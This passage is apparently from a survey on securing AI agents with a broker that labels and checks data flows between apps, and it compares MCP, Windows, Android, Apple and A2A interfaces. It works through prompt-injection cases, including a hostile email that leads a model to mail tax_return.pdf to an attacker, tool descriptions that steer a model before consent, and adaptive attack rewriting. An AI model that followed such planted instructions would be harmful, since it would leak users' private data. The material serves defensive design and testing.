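Users sometimes want data to leave its category. For example, a user might want an accountant to know the year's total medical costs without seeing the treatments. The total comes from medical records, so it keeps the medical label, and the basic rule blocks its release to the accountant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the usual exceptions. Declassification permits a specific release of secret data, and endorsement lets a system treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

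A release policy can restrict what the system releases, who may release it, and where and when. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to an exact message and recipient and allows it only once. A broker could do this for the accountant by showing the user the total and the accountant's address.

FIDES can also make exceptions by data type. For example, it can exempt a quarantined model's true-or-false answer about a secret file. But about thirty such answers could reveal a nine-digit number, so a broker would need to limit how many it allows in total across messages.

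Letting a model decide what is safe to release is riskier. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a confidentiality theorem that holds only if a release function never approves text derived from protected records. A separate model call performs that function by judging whether the proposed text is related to the records. If the model judges a paraphrase of the records to be unrelated, the theorem's condition no longer holds. A broker should limit its classifiers as Agent libOS does, letting them block a release or refer it for review but not approve it.

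### Labels that spread too far

Labels accumulate as an agent works. *SPA* (2026) explains that in FIDES, the label on the planner's context combines the labels of everything the planner has seen. One untrusted message can therefore restrict every later step.

Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks this blocks when nobody is attacking. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the basic agent completed 93.3% without policy checks but only 20.0% with them. FIDES completed 47.6% with checks, because its variables keep some untrusted text out of the context. In banking, the basic agent fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of the remaining banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy did not let an untrusted file direct a payment.

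A more permissive method identifies which messages influenced the model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the other messages' labels no longer apply. GAAP lets the plan select which results to show the model, and only those results' labels carry over to the next plan. Stanley and colleagues saw no failures from excessive labelling, but they tested only 20 tasks, and a calendar or mailbox with years of data would be a harder test.

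### Data an app already holds

A broker's records begin when the user starts using it. By then, the calendar company may already have years of entries, and the user can add more through its website, bypassing the broker. GAAP's log does not include these entries. GAAP still labels any reply from the calendar with its source and asks before sharing it, but it cannot warn the user that the reply may contain an old medical appointment.

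Companies can also exchange data without the agent. If the calendar company's server sends the entry directly to the travel company's server, the broker cannot block or record the exchange because no message passes through it. The broker could only have limited what the calendar company received on Monday, for example by having the appointment app send "busy" instead of the title.

### Channels outside the messages

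In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program from transmitting information to any program except its caller. Even a program with no direct connection to others may be able to leak information by writing it to shared storage or encoding it in a legitimate output, such as the amount on its bill. It may also use a covert channel, which is something not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the computer's load.

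Suppose the appointment app and the travel app secretly cooperate on the same computer. The appointment app could keep the processor busy for a second to signal a 1 and stay idle to signal a 0. The travel app could read the signal by timing its own work. No message passes between them, so the broker has nothing to label. Giving each app a fixed share of processor time would make this harder but waste capacity when an app is idle.

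Confinement must also cover every untrusted program that the confined program calls. If the appointment app is allowed to call an outside translation service, that service could leak the data instead.

Li and colleagues exclude side channels from ACE's guarantees, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets. GAAP closes one side channel by labeling the error from a blocked call with the same private items, so the agent cannot use the refusal to reveal them. An outsider can still see when and in what order the user makes requests.

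### Inside the receiving app

Suppose the travel company promises to use a passport number only for check-in and delete it afterwards. The broker can attach those terms to the message, but the company's server receives an ordinary copy of the number, and its software can ignore the terms. The broker cannot inspect the company's database or backups, so it cannot verify a deletion notice from the company. Agent libOS explicitly does not claim to control a recipient after delivery.

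A contract can prohibit other uses of the data and give the user or the broker's operator a remedy. An operator that runs an app store could make such terms a condition of listing and remove publishers that break them. These measures may deter a company with a business to protect, but they do little against one that is hard to identify or sue. Someone also has to discover the breach, and as *A Note on the Confinement Problem* points out, a customer generally gets no sign that a service has leaked confidential data.

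Audits can provide some evidence of what apps do with data after they receive it. GAAP logs each item it discloses, along with the recipient, the time and the values in the call, so an investigator can tell which companies received a leaked passport number through the agent, but not which of them leaked it. For some data, a broker could give each app a different value, such as a separate forwarding address for the user's email. Unwanted mail to one of those addresses would point to the app that was given that address. An auditor with access to a company's systems could learn more, but would still rely on the records the company keeps.

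Running apps locally can prevent some misuse of data. ACE runs apps in containers, which are isolated environments with restricted access to the computer, and gives each app only the privileges it needs. A document summariser run this way without network access can read a confidential file but cannot send it to the app's developer. The broker controls the summary returned and can delete the container afterwards, so the app keeps no copy. This protection depends on the container's isolation working and does not stop leaks through covert channels.

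For sensitive work, a broker should therefore prefer an app that can run locally without a network connection. Airline check-in cannot work this way, because the airline's own systems need the passport number. The broker can limit the disclosure to the details that check-in requires, but the user has to trust the airline with those details afterwards.

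## Testing a broker and counting its cost

Evaluations of brokers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal, and utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Implementers need both measures because a broker that refused every request would stop every attack, but the agent would complete no tasks. The attack success rate also depends on what the testers count as success, who answers the consent prompts, and how well the model resists the attacks without a broker.

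Many of the published figures come from two benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases. In each, the agent calls an app to fulfil the user's request, and the app's reply contains a planted instruction to call a different app, either to cause harm (510 cases) or to steal data (544 cases). AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The agent's calls change those accounts over several steps, so the final state shows whether the task or the attack succeeded.

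### 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT

Wu and colleagues extended InjecAgent to 1,598 attacks by adding 544 that try to steal data from the system's own memory. They ran the attacks on IsolateGPT and on VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both systems used GPT-4. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded.

For IsolateGPT, they counted how often an attack got as far as a permission dialog rather than how often it succeeded, because an attack there needs the user's permission to reach another app or the hub's data. A dialog appeared in 7.6% of attacks, or about 121 times, and always included a warning. The table combines their nine categories into three.

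| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded on VanillaGPT | Reached a dialog on IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse another app | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the system's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The added attacks were weak, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the wording of the attacks. It assumed that the memory describes data the same way an app does. Without these attacks, the overall figures would be 29.0% for VanillaGPT and 10.6% for IsolateGPT.

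Wu and colleagues found that many attacks failed because GPT-4 detected the planted instructions. The 7.6% therefore depends on the model as well as the broker, and a model that followed such instructions more often would probably produce more dialogs.

### If the user says yes

No human subjects answered these dialogs. The instructions for reproducing the experiments assume that users refuse any request with a warning, and tell reviewers to deny the requests in two of the case studies.

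If users instead grant a share g of the dialogs, and an attack succeeds exactly when users grant its dialog, the remaining success rate is 7.6% × g.

| Share of dialogs granted | Remaining success rate | Successful attacks out of 1,598 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 12 |
| 50% | 3.8% | 61 |
| 90% | 6.8% | 109 |

Even users who granted every permission request would face fewer successful attacks than on VanillaGPT. At the 40% approval rate from Yan's study, 3.0% of attacks would succeed, though participants in that study saw different prompts. The estimate may be too high, since some attacks would need several approvals, but it covers only attacks that cross from one app to another or to the hub. An attack that stays inside the email app produces no dialog, and neither does one that a standing permission already covers.

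### Warnings about harmless requests

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the hub warns about harmless requests. An implementer needs that rate to judge the warnings, because a hub that attached a warning to every request would also warn about 100% of attacks.

Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. It raised a false alarm in 22 of the 97 tasks, or 23%. The rate was 32.5% for workplace tasks, 23.8% for Slack, 15% for travel and 6.25% for banking.

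Such a rate of false warnings matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks contain an attack. Those 100 would produce about eight genuine warnings, while the 9,900 harmless tasks would produce over 2,200 false ones. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two models and two benchmarks. Still, a user who sees hundreds of false warnings for each genuine one will probably stop taking them seriously.

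### Time and money

Wu and colleagues also timed 103 harmless queries from LangChain's benchmarks. For 75.73% of them, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than VanillaGPT. However, 62 of the queries used at most one app, which leaves a broker little to do.

| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 1.10 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 1.22 |
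| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 2.16 |
| Several apps that collaborate | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 1.99 |

Queries that used several apps took about twice as long. Total time across all 103 queries rose by 56%. Someone who wants a broker because their apps need to work together can expect the ratios in the last two rows.

Planning and retrieving data from memory account for nearly all of the extra time. Some of that time is avoidable, because the test started every spoke from scratch, whereas a system in regular use could keep spokes running. Wu and colleagues also suggest doing some of this work in parallel and showing each spoke fewer functions.

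The measurements exclude the time users would spend responding to permission requests, because the test granted every permission automatically. If users responded as quickly as Yan's participants, the three consent points in one exchange would add 24 seconds to a collaborative query that already takes 49 seconds.

IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as VanillaGPT on a sample of 10% of the queries, but that ratio is uncertain because the sample had only about ten queries. Wu and colleagues note that a later model, GPT-4o, cost about a twelfth as much as the version of GPT-4 they used. Cheaper models lower the cost of both systems but don't necessarily change the ratio between them.

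### ACE's perfect score

Li and colleagues ran the original 1,054 InjecAgent cases on ACE, and none led to a call to an attacker's app with any model they used. This result is expected because no model in ACE's design reads an app's reply, so the test mainly confirms that the code follows the design.

Task success varied much more. The best pairing, with GPT-4o as the abstract planner and o3-mini as the concrete planner, completed 75.2% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for GPT-4o in both roles. Most of the difference came from matching the abstract app to the right installed app, which succeeded in 82.1% of cases with o3-mini and 55.3% with GPT-4o.

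These failures also count as successful defences in the security score. When ACE doesn't select the user's app, that app presumably never runs, so it never returns the planted instruction. With GPT-4o in both roles, this would apply to nearly 45% of the cases.

The metric also counts only calls to an attacker's app. It would not count a false fare from QuickRide, a payment to the wrong account through the user's own banking app, or a misleading summary that the user believes. It also excludes cases where ACE chooses an attacker's app because of the app's description. Ji and colleagues found such a case on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where some hostile tools resemble the ones the user needs. When asked how economic changes affect clients' investments, ACE chose the attacker's market-analysis tool over the legitimate source of market data.

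Zero successful attacks in 1,054 independent trials would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The InjecAgent cases are not independent, because they reuse 17 user apps, and they are not a random sample of what attackers will try, so the zero applies only to these cases.

### Several designs on the same model

Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, ACE and CaMeL with GPT-4o, which makes the three easier to compare.

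| | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | ACE | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 2.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 15.62% | 0.52% | Not tested | 1.21% |
| Attack success, Agent Security Bench | 31.04% | 0% | 0.12% | 7.15% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 80.41% | 37.11% | Not tested | 59.79% |
| Average time per AgentDojo task | 5.0 s | 13.4 s | Not tested | 17.3 s |
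| Average tokens per AgentDojo task | 8,020 | 4,358 | Not tested | 5,083 |

The first row shows why an unprotected baseline is necessary. GPT-4o resisted over 97% of the InjecAgent attacks without any protection, so a score of zero on that benchmark is weak evidence that any of the designs works.

IsolateGPT's utility looks much worse on AgentDojo than in its designers' own tests. Wu and colleagues found no loss of function. Both of their systems correctly answered 95% of collaborative queries and all other queries that used apps. But their benchmarks were simpler. In the test with several apps, for example, each of 26 apps types one letter of the alphabet. On AgentDojo, IsolateGPT completed 42 fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. The 22 false alarms could explain about half of that loss if each one ended its task.

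The token counts seem to contradict the finding that IsolateGPT costs more. Ji and colleagues attribute the low counts to shorter isolated contexts and fewer agent turns, but a task that fails early may also use few tokens. Per completed task, IsolateGPT used about 11,700 tokens, compared with 10,000 for the unprotected agent and 8,500 for CaMeL.

CaMeL completed 72.5% of workplace tasks, nearly as many as the unprotected agent's 75%, but only 25% of travel tasks, compared with 70%. Travel tasks may depend more on details that the agent discovers while working. Similar-looking tools account for much of CaMeL's higher attack success rate on Agent Security Bench. All of the CaMeL figures are for the system without its policies.

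A design can also perform differently when adapted to another kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) applied a CaMeL-style control and the rules of Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands. The CaMeL-style control left the attack success rate roughly unchanged, and Progent reduced utility by 64–75% on three of the four models with utility measurements. *INFUSE* acknowledges that these results apply only to the adaptations, but they suggest that a broker's test results may not carry over to an agent whose requests lack declared fields.

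### Attackers who adapt

All the results in the last table come from attacks written in advance and used unchanged against every system. The wording of an attack greatly affects its success rate. On AgentDojo, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 15.62% of the time on average across four templates, but one template succeeded 47.69% of the time and the others each less than 6%. A defence that recognised only the strongest template would look very effective, but an attacker could get past it by rewording the attack.

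*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates that rewriting. It first scores existing attacks against the defended agent. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the scores to suggest why some attacks worked better than others, then writes a new version. The method plants this version in data the agent will read and counts how many user tasks it hijacks. After six rounds, *AutoDojo* keeps the best new version. The attacker sees only whether attacks succeed and does not know which defence is running.

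They tested ten defences. PIGuard, a filter that detects planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions but also uses a model to judge instructions, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall because it relies on where data came from, which new wording does not change. It also reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

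Attack success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. In tasks such as "do everything on my to-do list", the user names no action and the agent takes its instructions from the text. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adapted attacks on these tasks, compared with 17.3% on tasks where the user specified the action and all its details. A broker's test set should include both kinds of request, in roughly the same proportions as in actual use.

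Other studies found similar gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one model trained to resist attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that this training offered essentially no protection against attackers who adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded up to 50.0% of the time despite defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

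A test of a broker should let the attacker change the attack's goal as well as its wording. Ji and colleagues had a model rewrite AgentDojo's attacks to use functions that the user's task already needed. For example, instead of emailing the user's messages to the attacker, an attack might copy them into a file and share it. The success rate rose from 0.48% to 1.91% against IsolateGPT and from 0.95% to 1.90% against CaMeL. These rates are still low, and the increases are approximate because a model judged success in the new tests, while AgentDojo's own checks did so in the old ones. But IsolateGPT's warnings are least able to catch requests that fit the plan.

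Adaptive testing can also miss attacks. If an automated search's first attempts all fail, it may have nothing to improve on, though people may still find an attack that works. *RAISED* (2026) had this problem and does not count its failed search as evidence that its defence is robust. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that leading models have saturated the fixed benchmarks since autumn 2025, while human testers continue to find successful attacks. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants found successful attacks on every model.

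### How old the models are

The main results for IsolateGPT, ACE and CaMeL come from old models. Wu and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5. Ji and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a check on DeepSeek-V3. No one appears to have published a rerun of IsolateGPT or ACE on a 2026 model.

In one of the newer tests of CaMeL, Ma and colleagues used five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less utility as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems plausible, and ACE might benefit in the same way, since its results depended heavily on the model that matched the apps. Newer models may also ignore more planted instructions, which would mean fewer dialogs in IsolateGPT even if the broker had not improved.

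### A short test list

A team building a broker can start with the six tests below. It should also run them on an unprotected agent, mix in harmless requests, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* recommends longer tasks in which conditions change, which would especially suit the last three tests.

| Test | What to try | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
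| Bypass | From inside one app, try to reach another app, the broker's memory or an unapproved address directly | Any data or command that arrives without passing through the broker |
| Malformed message | Send wrong types, extra fields, very long strings, forged identifiers and false claims of consent | The broker delivers the message or shows its text to a model |
| False description | Install an app that lacks the function it claims, and one whose description attacks a competitor | The false app receives private data, or the competitor loses requests |
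| Hostile reply | Let attackers revise the wording and the goal, including goals that fit the current plan | An extra call, a changed argument, or a change to another app's answer |
| Chained release | Put a marked medical appointment in one app, then run a series of permitted exchanges over several days | The appointment reaches an app that the user has not allowed to receive it |
| Inattentive user | Grant 10%, 50% and 90% of prompts at random, then repeat the test with people who are busy with a task of their own | More successful attacks than the team set as its limit beforehand, or so many false warnings that people stop reading them |

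## Comparing current agent platforms with the design

IsolateGPT, ACE and CaMeL are research designs. Developers who connect an app to an agent today are more likely to use an interface published by a standards project or an operating system vendor. This section compares each interface with brokered communication on six points: who the broker is, whether apps can bypass it, who writes the message formats, whether messages may contain free text, what the user approves, and who controls the data afterwards.

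### Five interfaces

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides an agent's software into a host, clients and servers. The host is the program the user works with, such as a chat application. A server offers an app's functions, and a client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The host is the broker, because Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it responsible for consent, security policy, contact between servers, and merging the context from all the clients.

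In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of MCP support in Windows. Developers register their MCP servers on the computer as "agent connectors". TechSpective (2025), a technology site, reported that all calls to these connectors pass through an operating system proxy that handles identity, permissions, consent and audit logs.

AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16, lets an app declare functions that an agent can call through the operating system. App Intents, which Apple introduced with iOS 16, lets an app declare actions for Siri, Spotlight and the Shortcuts app.

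The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now runs, lets agents send messages directly to each other without requiring a broker. The agents may belong to different companies.

| | MCP, July 2026 | Windows connectors, preview | AppFunctions, Android 16 | App Intents, iOS 16 onwards | A2A, version 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the broker? | The host | A Windows proxy and the host | Android delivers calls that the agent chooses | The operating system | Nobody, unless a developer adds one |
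| Can apps go round it? | Yes, over the internet or through shared files | Yes, by the same routes, though with access to fewer files | Yes, over the internet | Yes, over the internet | There is nothing to go round |
| Who writes the formats? | Each server's developer | Each server's developer | Each app's developer | Each app's developer, or Apple for some common actions | The protocol sets the envelope, and the agents choose the content |
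| May free text pass? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does the user approve? | Whatever the host asks about | Which servers an agent may use, and file access for a whole host | Whatever the agent asks about | Whatever the system or the app asks about | Whatever each agent asks about |
| Who controls later flows? | The host, with no set rules | The host, while Windows keeps logs | The agent | The system, until it delivers the data | Each agent separately |

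All five allow free text, so none prevents prompt injection by its message format alone. They differ most in the first two rows and in what the user approves.

### What MCP requires, and of whom

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires ("MUST") servers to validate their inputs, control access, limit how often hosts call them and sanitise their outputs. It recommends ("SHOULD") that the host's client ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a call's inputs before sending them, and validate results before the model reads them. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. A developer can depart from these recommendations and still conform to MCP's specification.

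This division suits a company that needs to protect its server from unknown hosts. It does not suit apps that distrust each other, because a hostile server can ignore every requirement and a host can skip every recommended check and still conform. However, the specification does require clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, which are the servers' hints about what their tools do.

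MCP keeps connections to different servers separate. A server receives what the host sends it, and the full conversation stays with the host. However, the design principle that servers should not "see into" one another limits what servers can read, but doesn't cover what the model does with text from several of them. MCP doesn't require a separate context for each server.

### The annual report in one context

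Suppose a user asks an MCP host to email John Doe and attach annual_report.pdf. The host loads both the email server and the drive server into one model context, and the inbox contains a hostile message.

1. The host's two clients fetch the servers' lists of tools, and the host puts both sets of descriptions into the context.
2. The model searches the mailbox for John Doe's address. The results include the hostile message, which directs the model to a different file and recipient.
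3. The model asks the drive server for tax_return.pdf. The name is a valid string and the user has given the host access to the drive, so the server returns the file.
4. The model asks the email server to send the file to the attacker.

Every message travels over the right connection in the right format, and neither server reads the conversation or contacts the other. The host is still a confused deputy, like the unprotected agent in Wu and colleagues' test, and only a confirmation prompt at the third or fourth step gives the user a chance to stop it.

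MCP's maintainers discuss this kind of combination in a March 2026 post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They cite what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email server provides all three by itself, and a drive adds more private data. The maintainers warn that reviewing annotations one at a time misses the interactions that determine a tool's risk in a given session.

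Several proposals would add annotations for trust and sensitivity, including `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. GitHub and OpenAI wrote some of these proposals together after finding gaps in MCP while using it in their products. If an independent reviewer supplied the hints, a host could treat them as labels and block flows between tools, much as FIDES does.

### Building a stricter host

A developer can avoid the attack without changing either server. The host can give each server its own context, fix the plan first, and let the drive server supply only a file the user has named. MCP permits all of this, but a strict host has to depart from some of the specification's recommendations and fill in what the specification leaves open.

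For example, a tool may declare an output schema for its replies, which would let MetroHail return its fare as a number. The schema is optional, and clients are advised but not required to validate against it. For backward compatibility, the server should also send the same data as a block of text. If the host validates the number but gives the model the text, the check doesn't protect the model, because a hostile server can put anything in the text. In August 2026, Model Context Protocol acknowledged that a server's developer can't know which version a client will show to the model, and planned to settle on one contract. Until then, a broker should discard the text whenever it has a valid structured result.

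Model Context Protocol recommends giving the model a tool's error messages so that it can correct its request. But Ji and colleagues used an error message to get hostile text past CaMeL's separation, so a broker should pass on only the fact that the call failed, or a code from a fixed list.

The host also needs its own way to identify each server. Tool names need to be unique only within a server, so two servers can both offer `search`. The name a server gives itself isn't guaranteed to be unique either, and the specification advises against using it to tell servers apart. A broker that routed by these names could send a request meant for the drive to an impostor.

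Identifiers for stored items raise the confused deputy problem again. A shopping server can return a basket identifier, which the model includes in later calls. Under the specification, the identifier is "a name, not a capability" when the server authenticates its callers, and the server is supposed to check the caller's authorisation each time. But the caller is the host, which has the user's authority no matter which app's text led the model to choose that basket. The server's check can keep out other users, but it can't detect that QuickRide influenced the choice. The broker has to record which identifiers belong to the current task.

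An MCP server may change its list of tools. It should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but MCP's rules for tools don't require a host to ask the user for permission again. A standing permission for a tool called `fetch_file` could then still apply after the tool's description and fields change. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about relying on remembered checks for this reason. A host can store a hash of each tool's definition with the permission and cancel the permission if the hash changes.

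### Questions that come back from the server

In MCP, a server sometimes needs something from the host before it can finish a call. It can request information from the user (elicitation), text generated by the host's model (sampling), or a list of the folders it may work with (roots).

Earlier versions let the server send these as requests over an open connection. In the July 2026 version, the server answers the call with a result marked "input required" and a list of what it needs. The client collects the answers and repeats the original call with them attached. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers had asked for a protocol without persistent sessions because it makes servers more reliable and easier to scale.

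The new version also turned an old recommendation into a rule. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explained before the release, a server may now ask for something only while it is processing a client's request. Every question therefore traces back to something the user or the agent started. This prevents a server from prompting the user at random, but QuickRide could still respond to a fare request by falsely claiming that it needs a passport number. The host should therefore show QuickRide's message as a quotation.

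Supabase, a database company, plans to use elicitation to ask the user for confirmation before its tools take actions such as running a query that would delete data. This protects the user from the agent's mistakes as long as the server is honest. It can't replace the host's consent prompt, because a hostile server would skip the question or describe the action falsely.

The July release deprecated sampling and roots. They will keep working for at least twelve months, but new implementations should not adopt them. A host that still supports sampling should run it in a separate context without tools, because each request passes text from the server to the host's model.

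### A file that the model does not read

In November 2026, Model Context Protocol published a draft extension for transferring files, which would change the attachment example considerably. The model still requests the action, but the host moves the file:

1. The host gets the user's approval to send annual_report.pdf, or applies a policy if no user is present.
2. It sends the email server the file's name, type and size, without the contents.
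3. The server checks these details and returns an upload address.
4. The host uploads the file to that address and repeats the original call. The server confirms that the file arrived before it runs the tool.

Neither the contents nor the address enters the model's context, so hostile text inside the report can't redirect the model during the transfer. The same is true of the fully typed request format. Hostile text from elsewhere can still lead the model to request the wrong file, so the user has to check the name.

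The host asks the user for approval in the first step but learns the upload address only in the third. A malicious server could therefore have the host upload the file to a public address that the server controls. The maintainers acknowledge that the approval does not cover the destination. Their draft recommends a list of permitted addresses for uploads authorised by the address itself, but they have not decided whether to require it. A stricter host could wait for the address before asking the user, so that the approval covers the whole transfer. This would be a small change, because the host already sends the contents only after the server has replied.

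The extension is experimental and had no reference implementation when the maintainers published the draft. They expected to finish it by the end of 2026.

### One permission for every connector

Windows adds an operating system boundary around the server's code, which MCP lacks. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, Windows runs a contained server in a separate session under a separate user account. The server can't see the user's open windows, and by default it can't read the user's files, settings or credentials. Users and administrators can decide which servers each agent may use, and Microsoft provides logs of the exchanges.

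File permissions are much broader. When a server needs access to one of the user's standard folders, Windows prompts the user to grant it. The permission is granted to the host, so every server that host uses gets it.

Suppose the drive server keeps copies of the user's files in the Documents folder, and the user lets it read that folder. The email server under the same host can now read the folder too. Because contained servers can also use the internet, the email server could read tax_return.pdf and send it to its developer without calling the drive server, so the proxy would have no call to check or log. This violates Anderson's requirement that the mechanism run on every access, even though Windows has isolated both servers from the user's session.

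Microsoft states this rule but gives no reason for it. The rule does reduce the number of prompts. If five servers each need the same three folders, granting permission per host takes three prompts, while granting it per server takes 15. A safer way to reduce prompts would be to list the five servers in a single question and let the user untick some of them.

Containment also depends on how the developer packages the server. Windows always contains packaged apps with a verified package identity, but it can't yet contain MCP bundles, a simpler format for distributing servers. A setting meant for testing lets those bundles run with more access. Containment doesn't stop hostile text in a valid reply from reaching the host's model.

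Outsiders find the checks hard to assess. Researchers at Origin reverse-engineered the registry and found a database that stores users' consent decisions, but they wrote that how Windows validates clients and enforces access remains largely undocumented. The software is a preview, so Microsoft may change these details before the final release.

### Android and Apple

On the phone platforms, every call goes through the operating system. On Android, an agent needs a special permission to call AppFunctions, and only the system can connect to the part of an app that runs them. This avoids the weakness Chin and colleagues found in Android intents, where any app could often trigger another app's functions.

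The agent chooses which function to call and with what arguments, and Android does not decide whether the call makes sense. The interface in Android 16 also lets the agent decide whether to ask the user before a call. Each app's developer writes the types and descriptions of its functions. An email app's reply goes back to the agent, and if the agent puts it in the same context as the drive app's functions, the annual report is exposed to the same attack as under MCP.

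With App Intents, an app declares each action and its parameters as types in code, and the system runs the action. Since iOS 18, Apple has written the formats for some common actions. This is close to the earlier advice that someone independent of the two apps should write the format, though these formats also contain text fields, which an action for sending an email needs. A developer can have an action ask for confirmation. That helps against a mistaken request, but as with Supabase's server, the app that would perform the action is the one that asks for confirmation.

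In the Shortcuts app, a user can connect actions from different apps in advance, passing one action's output to the next. Because the user has already fixed the steps, text in an email can't add another. This protection is weaker if a model chooses the actions while the task is running.

### Agents that talk directly

An A2A agent publishes a card that gives its address, its skills and the forms of authentication it accepts. Another agent reads the card and sends messages made of text, files or structured data. The receiving agent does not have to reveal its model, tools or plans.

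A2A requires servers to authenticate their callers but leaves developers to decide what each caller may do. Version 0.3 also allows signatures on agent cards. As with InterSAGE's manifests, a signature shows who wrote a card but not whether the agent really has the skills listed. A2A also has no party that sees both sides of a task on the user's behalf, so nobody can ask the user one question about a whole exchange or follow the data from one agent to a third.

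If the email and drive apps were A2A agents, the email agent could ask the drive agent for annual_report.pdf directly. The request would identify the email agent as its sender, but the drive agent could not tell whether the user wanted the file or a hostile email had prompted the request. The drive agent's reply could also contain text that redirects the email agent. Each agent would need its own defence against the other, including its own record of what the user had allowed.

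Direct exchange has an advantage between companies, because no single company has to handle everyone's messages. A user can still run a personal broker on their side. All of the user's apps would communicate through it, and it would use A2A only to reach outside agents, treating every reply as untrusted.

### Instructions that arrive before consent

A security failure in MCP shows why the timing of consent matters. *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, April 2025) describes how a malicious server can influence a model before the agent calls any of the server's tools. When the host connects to the server, it requests the tool descriptions and puts them into the model's context. If a description contains instructions, the model may follow them while it uses other apps, even if the user never approves a call to the malicious server.

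Under MCP, users approved calls to a tool, but the model had already received the tool's description by then. A harmful description could therefore get around MCP's safety principle, which was that a tool could do harm only after the user had agreed to call it. Li and colleagues used the same gap with a QuickRide description that kept MetroHail out of the plan.

Trail of Bits, a security company, also doubted that confirmation prompts would catch the result. A programmer working in an unfamiliar language is unlikely to notice a harmful addition to an otherwise normal-looking command. The company argued that such a programmer becomes a "human-as-the-rubber-stamp".

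Later changes to the specification have not closed this gap. The July 2026 rules for tools still have each server supply a free-text description for the model to use. They recommend showing the user which tools are available to the model, which would reveal that a server is connected but not necessarily what its descriptions contain. The rule that servers may send questions only during a call doesn't help, because the host itself requests the descriptions. That leaves the remedy to the host, which can hold back a new server's descriptions until someone has reviewed them, or compare them one at a time with an abstract plan, as ACE does.

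### Why the platforms are looser

Compatibility is probably the main reason. MCP's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build, so the host handles the complicated work. Developers can also add features gradually and stay compatible with older versions. In July 2026, the official libraries had nearly half a billion downloads a month. If the next version required every tool to return only typed fields, many existing servers would stop working with new hosts. The maintainers also don't prescribe how a host should ask for permission, because a chat application and an unattended service need different interfaces.

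Akamai, which sells network security products, objects that the July version leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves, but credits it with removing older risks, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. Microsoft uses a similar concern to argue for its own product, saying apps and middleware can't provide security, consent and control without help from the operating system. The Windows file permissions show that moving the check into the operating system is not enough if the permission is too broad.

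A shared context is also faster, because the model can read one app's reply and call the next app immediately, without the delays that Wu and colleagues measured in IsolateGPT. The July version of MCP lets any copy of a server answer any request, which makes large services easier to run but does not change how the host separates the replies.

Each additional check may mean another prompt for the user. MCP recommends that hosts ask for confirmation but doesn't specify how often, and Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents differed on this. A developer can reduce prompts by reusing decisions the user has already made, without merging the apps' contexts or sharing one app's file access with the others.
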